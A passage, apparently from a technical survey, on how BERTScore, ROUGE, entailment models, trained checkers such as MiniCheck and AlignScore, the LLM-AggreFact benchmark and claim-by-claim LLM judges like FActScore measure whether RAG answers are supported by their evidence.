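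2. The program calculates the cosine similarity between every token in the reference and every token in the answer. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two ten-token sentences give a ten-by-ten matrix of similarities.
3. For each token, the program picks the most similar token in the other text. This matching is "greedy" because several tokens can share the same match.
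4. The program averages the best similarities.

If the reference has *k* tokens with vectors **x**ᵢ and the answer has *m* tokens with vectors **y**ⱼ, the scores are:

*P* = (1/*m*) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(**x**ᵢ, **y**ⱼ)

*R* = (1/*k*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(**x**ᵢ, **y**ⱼ)

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Precision is the average of how well the reference matches each token in the answer. Recall is the average of how well the answer matches each token in the reference.

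An optional weighting gives rare words more influence. The weight of a token *w* is idf(*w*) = −log(*n* / *M*), where *M* is the number of reference sentences in the test set and *n* is the number that contain *w*. A token that appears in every sentence has a weight of 0, and one that appears in only 1 of 1,000 sentences has a weight of 6.9. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting helped with image captions but made no consistent difference in translation.

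Baseline rescaling makes the scores easier to read. Raw scores cluster near the top of the range, which is why even unrelated summaries scored so high in the tests by Gabriel and colleagues. The rescaled precision is (*P* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *P* is the raw precision and *b* is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. The same formula applies to recall and F1. Rescaling spreads the scores out without changing their order.

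### Replacing the reference answer with the evidence

BERTScore can also compare an answer directly with its evidence. Precision then relates to faithfulness, because it falls when the answer contains something that resembles nothing in the evidence. Recall relates to coverage, because it falls when the evidence contains something that resembles nothing in the answer, and F1 combines precision and recall.

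Recall is a crude measure of coverage because it counts every token in the evidence, whether or not it helps answer the question. An answer about the drug trial loses recall for leaving out the 412 adults as well as for leaving out the dizziness. When the evidence is several long documents, even an excellent short answer will have low recall.

Long evidence also creates accidental matches, which inflate precision. For example, the false answer "The drug lowered systolic pressure by 12 mmHg compared with placebo" has a ROUGE-1 precision of 1.00 against the trial passage. Every word of it appears there, including the 12, which is the length of the trial in weeks. BERTScore may score the 12 slightly lower because its context differs, but the passage still contains a close match.

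One remedy is to compare each sentence only with the most relevant parts of the source. *FFCI* (2020) tested this on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues rated. ROUGE and BERTScore correlated only weakly with faithfulness when computed against the reference summary or the full article. A version of BERTScore that matched summaries to individual source sentences performed best overall in that comparison.

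### Why a wrong number can outscore a correct paraphrase

BERTScore averages over tokens, so one wrong token has little effect. As an example with made-up similarities, suppose that nine tokens in the wrong-number answer match the reference at 0.98 and the "18" matches the "8" at 0.85. The score is (9 × 0.98 + 0.85) / 10 = 0.967. If the paraphrase's tokens match at an average of 0.90, the wrong answer scores higher than the correct paraphrase.

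Neither of BERTScore's adjustments fixes this. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.80 changes the two scores to 0.835 and 0.50, which are further apart but still in the wrong order. Giving the number three times the weight of any other token only lowers the false answer's score to 0.948. The error has even less effect in longer answers, lowering the score by 0.013 in a ten-token answer and by less than 0.003 in a fifty-token one.

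BERTScore can be high even when two sentences give very different figures. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.97 between two sentences that differ only in whether a company's revenue rose by 2% or 20%. In another test, "Revenue increased by 4%" scored 0.964 against a version with 3.56% and 0.976 against one with 40%, even though 3.56% is much closer to 4%. The paper's explanation is that BERT splits "3.56" into three tokens, while "4" and "40" are single tokens with similar vectors.

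BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to the size of a number. When Huang and colleagues changed a number in a sentence by various random amounts, the version with the smallest change outscored the one with the largest 92% of the time. In a harder test, which compared changes across different sentences, accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing. That test is less convincing because it treats "110 million" and "0.11 billion" as numerically far apart. Ranking wrong numbers by how far off they are is of little use for checking support, which requires separating a wrong number from a right one in different words.

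Negation causes a similar problem. Suppose an answer says "The drug did not lower systolic pressure by 8 mmHg against placebo", and ten of its tokens match the reference at 0.97 while the added "did" and "not" match at 0.80. Precision is 0.942. Recall is higher, at 0.97, because it scores only the reference's tokens, so the added words don't lower it. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier tests in which BERTScore fell for other kinds of alteration but stayed fairly high for negated sentences.

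Swapping roles can change a sentence's meaning without changing its words. "Placebo lowered systolic pressure by 8 mmHg against the drug" has a ROUGE-1 of 1.00 against the reference. BERTScore can change with the swap because its vectors depend on context. Zhang and colleagues tested this on sentence pairs created by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and the same flights in reverse. BERTScore separated true paraphrases from false ones with an AUC of about 0.69, against 0.53 to 0.65 for older measures. At that AUC, it would still score a false paraphrase above a true one about three times in ten.

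*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for changes that damage a text without lowering its BERTScore. Substituting numbers, dates and pronouns often did not lower the score, and sometimes raised it by a fraction of a percent. But each type of change went undetected in only some of the sentences.

### What the original study validated

Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with human ratings of 351 machine translation systems and 12 image captioning systems. The raters judged the quality of the translations and captions, not whether evidence supported each claim, so the study's high correlations do not apply to faithfulness.

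Even for translation, correlations were much higher for whole systems than for single sentences. On the main test set, from 2018, the system-level Pearson correlation for F1 was at least 0.988 for six of the seven languages translated into English. For Turkish, which had only five systems, it was 0.499. On single sentences, the Kendall correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.55, still well above BLEU's 0.15 to 0.42.

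In the image-captioning results, BERTScore recall had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as human-written ones, while precision had a correlation of −0.11. A paper that reports only "BERTScore" without saying which variant it used therefore leaves out important information.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that BERTScore has difficulty detecting factual errors. They ranked 560 translations from German by similarity to the reference. One that said "English" where the reference said "the German language" ranked 558th by human rating but 131st by BERTScore. Another, which gave a man's height as 1.80 metres instead of 5ft 11in, ranked 124th by human rating but 551st by BERTScore.

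### Tests against human labels of faithfulness

In the BBC study, Maynez and colleagues measured how well several metrics correlated with their raters' faithfulness labels. The Spearman correlation was 0.197 for ROUGE-1, 0.162 for ROUGE-2, 0.190 for BERTScore and 0.431 for an entailment model that compared the summary with the article. ROUGE and BERTScore were at a disadvantage because they compared each summary with the journalist's own, which often contained material the article didn't support. A summary could score higher by including the same material or lower by leaving it out.

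The scores did not rank the four summarization models reliably either:

| Model | BERTScore | Summaries rated faithful |
|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | 78.85 | 26.9% |
| TRANS2S | 75.69 | 20.7% |
| TCONVS2S | 75.23 | 21.5% |
| PTGEN | 74.30 | 24.7% |

BERTScore and the raters rank the same model first but the other three in opposite orders, so their Kendall correlation is zero. This is weak evidence because it covers only four models, and especially because the differences in BERTScore among the lower three were not statistically significant.

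Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, built a more detailed test from 2,250 summaries. They took 250 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DM (whose summaries average three sentences) and XSum (the BBC collection with one-sentence summaries). Three crowd workers labelled each sentence as supported or not and, if it was unsupported, chose the type of error, such as a wrong entity, a wrong relation or information from outside the article. A summary's human score was the average over its sentences.

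An ordinary correlation on these data would be misleading. Raters found errors in 92% of the XSum summaries but only 43% of the CNN/DM ones, so a metric could look good just by giving XSum summaries lower scores. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore used partial correlations. They subtracted the average metric score for each combination of system and collection from the individual metric scores, did the same for the human scores, and correlated the remainders. The result shows how well a metric separates a system's better summaries from its worse ones.

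In the table, ROUGE compares each generated summary with the reference summary, and BERTScore compares it with the article. The table also includes FactCC, an entailment-based checker trained on artificial errors, for comparison.

| Metric | Pearson, all | Spearman, all | Spearman, CNN/DM | Spearman, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
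| BERTScore recall | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Precision does better than recall, as expected when the article serves as the evidence. BERTScore precision beats FactCC on Pearson correlation, though not on Spearman. But all the correlations are too low for the metrics to pick out the unfaithful summaries.

Pagnoni and colleagues then recalculated the correlations, leaving out one category of error at a time. BERTScore's correlation came mostly from content that raters could not verify in the article, and very little of it came from wrong entities, relations or circumstances. This fits the earlier finding that additions are easier to detect than contradictions.

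BERTScore did worse on XSum, even though information from outside the article was most common there. This may be because nearly all the XSum summaries had errors and each was a single sentence, so the human scores varied little. *FEQA* (2020) also found lower correlations on XSum for all the metrics it tested, and suggests that faithfulness is harder to judge when a summary rewords its source heavily.

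ROUGE and BERTScore do not seem to track factual consistency any better when the source is long. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) compared both metrics with human ratings of long-document summaries, and most of the correlations with factual consistency were not statistically significant.

### Errors that resemble the reference

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, showed how much the metric depends on wording. For each German sentence, they had a faulty machine translation, a corrected version of that translation, and an independent human translation. In two setups, they checked whether BERTScore gave the correct candidate a higher score than the faulty one.

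When the human translation was the reference, BERTScore rated the corrected version above the faulty original at least 97% of the time for every type of error. When the corrected version was the reference, the faulty original shared most of the reference's wording, while the human translation expressed the same meaning in different words. BERTScore then rated the human translation higher 44% to 50% of the time for six of the seven error types, no better than chance, and 73% of the time for the seventh, untranslated words. BLEU did worse in both setups and rated the right candidate higher less than 13% of the time in the second, harder setup.

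The harder setup is closer to RAG, where a faulty answer often shares most of its wording with the evidence. Hanna and Bojar suggest that BERTScore is better for comparing very different systems than similar ones.

They also report that BERTScore gives lower scores to sentences with more errors, but their data support this only weakly. In essays by non-native speakers of English, the average score fell from 0.841 for sentences with one error to 0.812 for sentences with five. The average for the fully corrected versions fell by the same amount, from 0.850 to 0.821, because the one-error and five-error groups contained different sentences. Corrected versions scored higher than faulty ones by 0.009 for sentences with one error, 0.019 for those with three and 0.009 for those with five.

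### Tests on current models

Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, tested models on turning short lists of facts into sentences. They compared T5-large, an older model they trained for the task, with four newer models they only prompted. On one of their three datasets, T5-large had the highest BERTScore, 0.883, compared with 0.875 for the best prompted model, Nemotron-3-Ultra. But two LLM judges that checked the sentences against the facts rated T5-large less faithful than all four prompted models. Across the models' outputs on this dataset, the judges' faithfulness scores had Spearman correlations of only 0.06 to 0.36 with BERTScore and the other reference-based metrics.

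The low correlations partly reflect the judges' own errors. In a human check of 110 outputs from each model, 14 from T5-large and 9 from Nemotron were unfaithful, a difference that could be due to chance. The judges had missed 11 of the 12 outputs with unsupported additions.

The human labels still give reason to doubt BERTScore's higher score for T5-large. Ten of T5-large's outputs contradicted the facts or garbled a name or value, while none of Nemotron's did. T5-large also left out at least one fact in 11 outputs, compared with one for Nemotron. T5-large was trained on examples written in the same style as the references, which may have raised its similarity scores without making it more accurate.

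*In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026), which used GPT-5.6 models, similarly found that BERTScore and ROUGE-L correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with an automatic faithfulness metric. The comparison did not include human ratings, so it shows only that the metrics measure different things.

### Where similarity scores are useful

BERTScore is fast enough for an operator to score every answer after every change to a system. Zhang and colleagues used it to process about 190 sentence pairs per second on a single consumer graphics card. The same texts, model and settings also give the same score each time. Readers need to know those settings to compare scores between papers, but Schmidtová and colleagues found that 63% of the papers using ROUGE gave no implementation details.

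Word overlap can also work well when the correct answer is short, such as a name or a date, because an answer that contains the right words is then usually right. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) had people rate how well answers from Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, agreed with a known correct answer. Word-overlap metrics correlated strongly with the ratings for short answers but weakly for long ones.

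Similarity scores can also reveal gross failures, such as garbled or off-topic text. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) tested the three metrics on translations with different kinds of error. All three gave nonsense much lower scores than other faulty translations, but their average scores for one critical error and one minor error differed by at most 3 points. A sudden drop in BERTScore after a software update is a good reason to inspect the answers, but a steady score does not show that their numbers and negations are still right.

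## How do entailment models and trained classifiers check support?

An entailment model estimates whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. To check an answer, developers use the evidence as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. The model returns three probabilities that add up to 1, for entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction (it conflicts with the premise) and neutral (neither). Researchers also call this task natural language inference, or NLI.

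The premise "The drug lowered systolic pressure by 8 mmHg compared with placebo" entails "The drug lowered systolic pressure". It contradicts the same sentence with 18 in place of 8, and is neutral towards "High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke". Similarity metrics would give the false 18 mmHg version a very high score. An entailment model can do better if its training data includes pairs in which one changed word reverses the label. Since a faithful answer must be entailed by its evidence, most checkers count both contradiction and neutral as lack of support.

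### Why models trained on sentence pairs failed on documents

Most training examples for entailment models are pairs of single sentences, but the evidence for an answer is usually much longer. Early attempts to check summaries with these models had poor results. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 study in which choosing summaries by their entailment scores could increase the number of errors. In a 2020 study, an off-the-shelf model was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

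Laban and colleagues blamed the mismatch in length. They give an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary, whose last sentence has no support in the document. An entailment model that read both texts whole put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When it read one sentence from each text at a time, it gave these probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
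|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

SummaC-ZS, the simpler version of the SummaC metric, averages the highest score in each column, which gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. The columns show which sentence failed, but the average can hide that failure in a long summary. With nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04, the score would be 0.89.

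Taking the maximum also makes each sentence's score depend on a single probability, which may be wrong. SummaC-Conv instead uses the whole column, counting how many probabilities fall into each of 50 equal ranges and combining the counts using learned weights. Laban and colleagues trained those weights on 10,000 summaries, some with artificial errors.

The SummaC paper tested both versions of its method, SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv, on six datasets of news summaries with human labels, choosing a separate threshold for each dataset. Balanced accuracy was 72.1% for SummaC-ZS and 74.4% for SummaC-Conv, compared with 61.3% for an entailment model applied to whole documents.

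Splitting the texts explains only part of this gain. When the model was trained on MNLI alone, scoring sentence pairs, as SummaC-ZS does, instead of whole texts raised its score from 56.4% to 70.3%. When it was also trained on VitaminC, both methods scored 72.1%. VitaminC is built from Wikipedia edits and contains claims that one version of a sentence supports and the other refutes, so a model has to notice small changes to label them correctly. Better training data therefore removed most of the problem that Laban and colleagues had attributed to length, at least for news articles.

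Matching single sentences works less well for claims that combine facts from two of them. For example, "Eleven patients stopped taking the drug during the 12-week trial" draws on both the first and last sentences of the trial passage. When Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested SummaC on other data in *MiniCheck*, they split the documents into paragraphs rather than sentences because most of the claims required several sentences. This made SummaC faster and more accurate.

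### Checking answers by asking questions

Question-answering metrics are an alternative to these methods. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, started from the idea that a faithful summary and its source should give similar answers to the same questions. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, give the example of a summary that says "The Knicks beat the Bucks" when the article says they beat the Rockets. The metric picks a phrase from the summary ("the Bucks"), generates a question for it ("Who did the Knicks beat?"), answers the question from the article ("the Rockets") and scores how well the two answers match, here 0.20. *QuestEval* (2021) also generates questions from the source and answers them from the summary. This rewards summaries that cover more of the source, which Fabbri and colleagues argue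 confuses faithfulness with relevance. Question-answering metrics can show which phrase is wrong, but generating and answering the questions is slow. In a speed test by Laban and colleagues, QuestEval processed 23 documents a minute and SummaC more than 430.

*TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) compared 12 metrics of different types on 11 datasets covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. It converted all the human labels to yes or no and used AUC to measure how well each metric's scores for individual texts separated the two labels. Large entailment models and question-answering metrics did best, and combining the two types did better still, which suggests that they make different mistakes. All the metrics struggled with long inputs and with personal remarks such as "I remember the first one", which evidence can neither support nor refute.

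QAFactEval, a question-answering metric, beat the entailment-based SummaC on SummaC's own benchmark in 2021. But on the broader benchmark that Tang and colleagues assembled in 2024, QAFactEval scored 66.5%, behind SummaC-ZS at 67.9% and well behind classifiers trained specifically to check claims against documents.

### Training a checker for the task

AlignScore, released in 2023, is an entailment-style model with much broader training data. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore's developers converted datasets from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and summarization, into 4.7 million training examples, each pairing a context with a claim. AlignScore splits the evidence into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's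 highest score and averages those scores, much like SummaC-ZS but with larger pieces of evidence.

Tang and colleagues used far fewer examples but made them harder. Their checker, MiniCheck, learned partly from 14,000 synthetic examples designed to require reading several sentences together. Half of these began with a claim that a person had written. One such claim said that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at a stadium in Tijuana with a capacity of 3,000. The procedure had four main steps:

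1. GPT-3.5 split the claim into separate facts, here the number of people and the stadium's capacity.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only in combination. For the capacity, one said that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people, and the other that a renovation had doubled this.
3. GPT-4 wrote a document that included all the sentences and therefore supported the claim.
4. GPT-4 wrote other documents that each left out one sentence. Without the renovation, for instance, nothing in the document implies a capacity of 3,000.

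GPT-4 found that 53% of the documents from the last step still supported the claim despite the missing sentence, so the researchers discarded them. The researchers also paired each document with smaller claims made from some of the facts. The same claim could then be labelled supported with one document and unsupported with another, so the checker could not learn the label from the claim's wording alone.

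The other half began with real news articles. GPT-4 summarized each third of an article in one sentence. The researchers then deleted sentences from that third, one at a time, and GPT-4 labelled whether the remaining text still supported each fact in the summary.

The synthetic labels are noisy. Three of the researchers checked 40 examples of each kind, and the automatic labels matched their agreed verdicts 80% and 78% of the time. The researchers' individual verdicts matched the agreed ones only 85% and 88% of the time, so people also found many of the examples hard.

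The data still made a large difference. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 examples from ANLI, a collection of difficult entailment pairs, to this data and trained a 770-million-parameter model. Its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 59.9% when trained on the ANLI examples alone. GPT-4 scored 75.3% but cost over 400 times as much to run. The design of the examples mattered too. When the researchers trained a checker on correct summaries into which GPT-4 had inserted errors, it did worse than chance on the claims that required combining sentences.

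Another widely used classifier is HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, from the RAG company Vectara. Since 2023, Vectara has used it to rank language models by how often their summaries of supplied documents contain unsupported content. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6%. The newer models may be less faithful, or they may write summaries that HHEM misjudges more often, and readers cannot tell which from the ranking alone. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's own researchers cite limitations of current detectors and introduce a language-model judge that uses human-labelled examples.

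### Why a claim can fail when the evidence supports it

MiniCheck also handles long documents by splitting them, into chunks of about 500 words in the 770-million-parameter version. The checker scores the claim against each chunk and keeps the highest score:

support(*D*, *c*) = maxⱼ *M*(*d*ⱼ, *c*)

Here *c* is the claim, *d*ⱼ is the *j*th chunk of document *D*, and *M* is the checker's score. One chunk scoring above the threshold, usually 0.5, is enough to count the claim as supported, which is sensible when a single passage contains the evidence.

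But suppose a long report on the blood-pressure trial states near the beginning that 206 patients received the drug, and many pages later that eleven of them stopped taking it because of dizziness. An answer claims that about 5% of patients on the drug stopped for this reason. That is correct, since 11/206 is 5.3%, but neither chunk supports the figure alone. The checker might give the two chunks 0.10 and 0.35, so the claim would score 0.35 and fail. Splitting the claim into smaller ones wouldn't help, because the percentage depends on both numbers.

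Putting both passages into one input would solve the problem, but a system would first have to identify the right passages. Tang and colleagues mention this option but found it unnecessary for their datasets, which do not require combining widely separated evidence. Good results on those datasets are therefore weak evidence that a model can check claims that do require it.

Taking the maximum over chunks can also let false claims through. If a checker has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a claim on each irrelevant chunk, independently, then over 20 chunks it has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of accepting the claim at least once. The rule also ignores chunks that contradict the claim. If the report's summary gives a reduction of 8 mmHg and a correction at the end changes it to 6, the claim of 8 still passes.

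### LLM-AggreFact, the common test

Tang and colleagues assembled the LLM-AggreFact benchmark from existing datasets with human labels. It first had ten datasets and about 13,000 test claims. The maintainers later added Niu and colleagues' RAGTruth corpus, which brought the benchmark to 11 datasets and 29,320 claims. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a system has to decide whether a document supports a claim, without adjusting its threshold for each dataset. The overall score is the plain average of the 11 balanced accuracies.

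RAGTruth contains more than half of the benchmark's claims but accounts for one eleventh of the score, the same share as WiCE, which has 358 claims. Claims range from single facts to summaries of several sentences. For most of the datasets that have a label for partial support, the benchmark treats partially supported claims as unsupported.

The best score in 2024 was 77.4%, from Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger successor to the original MiniCheck. By November 2026, according to Hobbs and Hinson, the top five published systems were all "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of possible answers instead of generating text. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max led with 79.5%, about two points above the 2024 best. It was followed by Cloudflare's Clef (79.0%), Perplexity's Decider v1.2 and TypeSafe's Jev 1.13.0 (both 78.7%), and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5%).

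Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for their own system, GauntletScore, which combines two commercial decision models and a general language model. The system splits a claim into parts and asks more than one model a closed question about each part. It then combines the answers using Bayes' rule, starting from even odds that the claim is supported. If an answer is four times as likely for a supported claim as for an unsupported one, it changes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80. A second such answer would change them to 16:1, or 0.94.

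GauntletScore limits how far any one answer can move the odds, and it counts evidence against a claim only if two readers agree. When Readers A and B are both confident that the document supports a claim, the system skips Reader C, which costs more. Their agreement settled 20% of the test claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts matched the human label.

The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's result runs from 78.47% to 80.53%. The lower end is about the score of the fifth-place system, d1-ultra, so the order of the leading systems means little. GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by only 0.06 points. One of the benchmark's datasets, AggreFact-CNN, has 57 unsupported claims, and a different verdict on one of them would change the overall average by 100 / (57 × 2 × 11) = 0.08 points, which is more than that lead.

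On the full test, GauntletScore beat Reader A by 1.66 points and Reader B by 2.17. But on a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore scored 80.00%, while Reader C alone scored 79.63% with one question per claim. That difference could easily be due to chance, so combining readers may add little accuracy over a single strong model, although Hobbs and Hinson emphasize that GauntletScore also records the evidence behind each verdict. They founded the company that sells it, and its code is closed, but they released its verdicts so that others can recalculate the score.

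### Checkers that reason or name the error

Most trained checkers return a probability or a label without an explanation. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained a small model (1 billion parameters) to write short reasoning before its verdict. It scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 57.5% for a version trained to give only the verdict. A variant with extra science and arithmetic training scored 79.2%.

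These results are less impressive than a comparison with the leaderboard suggests, because ThinknCheck was trained on examples from LLM-AggreFact's development set, which contains the same 11 kinds of data as the test set. MiniCheck, by contrast, was trained on separate synthetic documents and entailment pairs.

The benefit of reasoning is also uncertain. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the version without reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 21.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing all its verdicts would raise the score to 78.3%, so a fault in reading its output or matching it to the labels seems more likely than an inability to check claims. If the same fault affected the LLM-AggreFact test, it would account for some of the 20-point gap.

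Even with reasoning, ThinknCheck did poorly on arithmetic. Rao and colleagues converted school mathematics problems into equal numbers of true and false claims, and the model labelled 52.2% of them correctly. The science variant labelled 61.0% correctly.

In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to find the relevant evidence, name the type of error, explain it and write a correction. The six error types, such as a wrong entity, come from the FRANK study by Pagnoni and colleagues. They used 15,660 training examples, most containing an error deliberately inserted using a language model.

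On a test of 519 examples made the same way, the better of the two models averaged 92.3% accuracy across the six error types and correct claims. The best general model, GPT-4o with one worked example in its prompt, reached 64.7%. But the trained model had learned from examples made by the same procedure that produced the test errors. When DeepSeek-V3.2 created the test errors instead, the trained model's accuracy fell to 81.5%, still far ahead of the general models.

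That advantage nearly disappeared on real errors in the FRANK summaries, where the same model scored 77.2% and DeepSeek-V3.2, given one worked example, scored 77.1%. For this test, Bai and colleagues reduced the categories to a yes-or-no decision. Naming the type of error may still help an editor correct an answer, but training on error types did not clearly make the model better at finding errors that people had labelled.

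### What limits the scores?

The leading systems have a balanced accuracy of about 60% on ExpertQA and about 90% on REVEAL. The table compares their balanced accuracies (in percent) in November 2026 with those Tang and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in early 2024.

| Dataset | Claims | Unsupported | GPT-4, 2024 | Top five published, 2026 | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 3,702 | 20% | 59.2 | 59.0–60.6 | 60.0 |
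| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 558 | 10% | 66.7 | 63.9–67.6 | 76.5 |
| TofuEval-MediaS (interview summaries) | 726 | 24% | 71.4 | 72.4–75.3 | 74.7 |
| AggreFact-XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 558 | 49% | 76.5 | 75.5–78.6 | 75.0 |
| ClaimVerify (search-engine answers) | 1,088 | 27% | 67.6 | 75.8–78.6 | 77.5 |
| FactCheck-GPT (facts from chatbot answers) | 1,566 | 76% | 79.9 | 77.0–80.8 | 80.9 |
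| TofuEval-MeetB (council meeting summaries) | 772 | 19% | 79.9 | 79.9–83.7 | 80.4 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims and their sources) | 358 | 69% | 80.4 | 82.7–87.1 | 81.9 |
| RAGTruth (RAG responses) | 16,371 | 8% | not included | 87.0–90.5 | 87.8 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 1,911 | 41% | 83.1 | 87.9–89.2 | 89.3 |
| REVEAL (steps in a model's reasoning) | 1,710 | 77% | 87.8 | 89.0–91.6 | 90.6 |

Newer models score well above GPT-4 on the same labels in ClaimVerify, WiCE and LFQA, so the low scores there in 2024 were clearly due in part to weaker models. Scores on ExpertQA and AggreFact-CNN have hardly changed, except for GauntletScore's result on AggreFact-CNN.

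In AggreFact-CNN, each claim is a summary of several sentences, often with just one wrong detail. GauntletScore can check the sentences separately, and it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while Reader A caught 21. Reader C judged each summary whole and still scored 75.0% on a sample, so the decision models' low scores seem to come at least partly from the models themselves. Because there are so few unsupported summaries, GauntletScore's interval on this dataset is wide, from 69.8% to 83.0%. Some of the summaries it missed may also be mislabeled, since Seo and colleagues found many wrong labels in their sample of AggreFact-CNN.

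On WiCE, GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for Reader A. AI agents reviewed a small sample of GauntletScore's errors and found that it had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial detail missing from the source. A system's score on such claims depends on whether it applies the same standard of support as the annotators.

Setting a different threshold for each dataset can correct for some of these differences in strictness. In the 2024 tests, this raised SummaC-Conv's average from 62.1% to 71.3%, but MiniCheck's only from 74.7% to 75.1%. It made little difference on ExpertQA, where no specialized checker got above 59.3% even with a threshold set for that dataset.

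Many different systems have scored about 60% on ExpertQA since 2024 while improving on other datasets, so the limit is more likely to come from the labels or the task than from the systems. Experts in 32 fields annotated the data, and they may have used background knowledge to decide whether a passage fully supported a sentence. A checker that sees only the passage could not reproduce such decisions.

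Results from Bai and colleagues also suggest that the low scores on LLM-AggreFact's version of ExpertQA come from its labels or choice of examples. In their tests, MiniCheck had a macro F1 of 72.9% on ExpertQA, while the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 59.0% on LLM-AggreFact's version of the dataset. When a fifth of the claims are unsupported, a balanced accuracy of 59% corresponds to a macro F1 of at most about 61%. A difference between MiniCheck versions is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the two tests probably used different examples or labels. All current checkers may still share a weakness that ExpertQA exposes. New annotators could help settle the question by labelling a few hundred of its claims from the passages alone.

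## How do language models judge support claim by claim?

MiniCheck and similar checkers assess individual claims, but a paragraph of a RAG answer often contains several. Many metrics therefore first use a general language model to split the answer into claims. The same model or another one, acting as an "LLM judge", then decides whether the evidence supports each claim.

Answer B about the blood-pressure trial reads: "The drug lowered systolic pressure by 18 mmHg over 12 weeks, and eleven patients stopped taking it because of dizziness." Scoring it takes four steps:

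1. Split the answer into claims. B has three: the reduction of 18 mmHg, the 12 weeks, and the eleven patients who stopped.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "Eleven patients stopped taking it" becomes "Eleven patients stopped taking the blood-pressure drug".
3. Ask the judge whether the evidence supports each claim. The trial passage supports the second and third, but it puts the reduction at 8 mmHg.
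4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims, which gives 2/3.

By the same steps, A scores 1/1, C scores 1/2 because the passage doesn't mention stroke, and D scores 4/4.

Step 2 can introduce errors. If the model took "it" to mean the placebo, the judge would rightly reject a claim the answer never made, and B would drop to 1/3.

### From FActScore to RAGChecker

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used this procedure to score biographies against Wikipedia. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote the biographies from memory, while PerplexityAI used a search engine. They split the text into individual facts because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They call the result "factual precision", but it measures support from one chosen source.

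A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a system's FActScore is the average of these scores over the prompts it answers. In the main study, annotators corrected a list of facts drafted by InstructGPT, and a second group labelled each fact, at a cost of $4 per biography. For a tenth of the data, two people labelled each fact, and they agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the system.

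InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. These figures depend on two conventions:

- Irrelevant facts count against a system. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and leaving those facts out would raise its score to about 85%.
- Refusals to answer don't count at all. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts, and scoring those as zero would lower it to 50.0%.

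Min and colleagues also automated both steps, and their estimates came within 2% of the human scores. This compares a system's average scores, in which facts wrongly marked as supported offset facts wrongly marked as unsupported, so it is weak evidence of how often the judge is right about a single fact.

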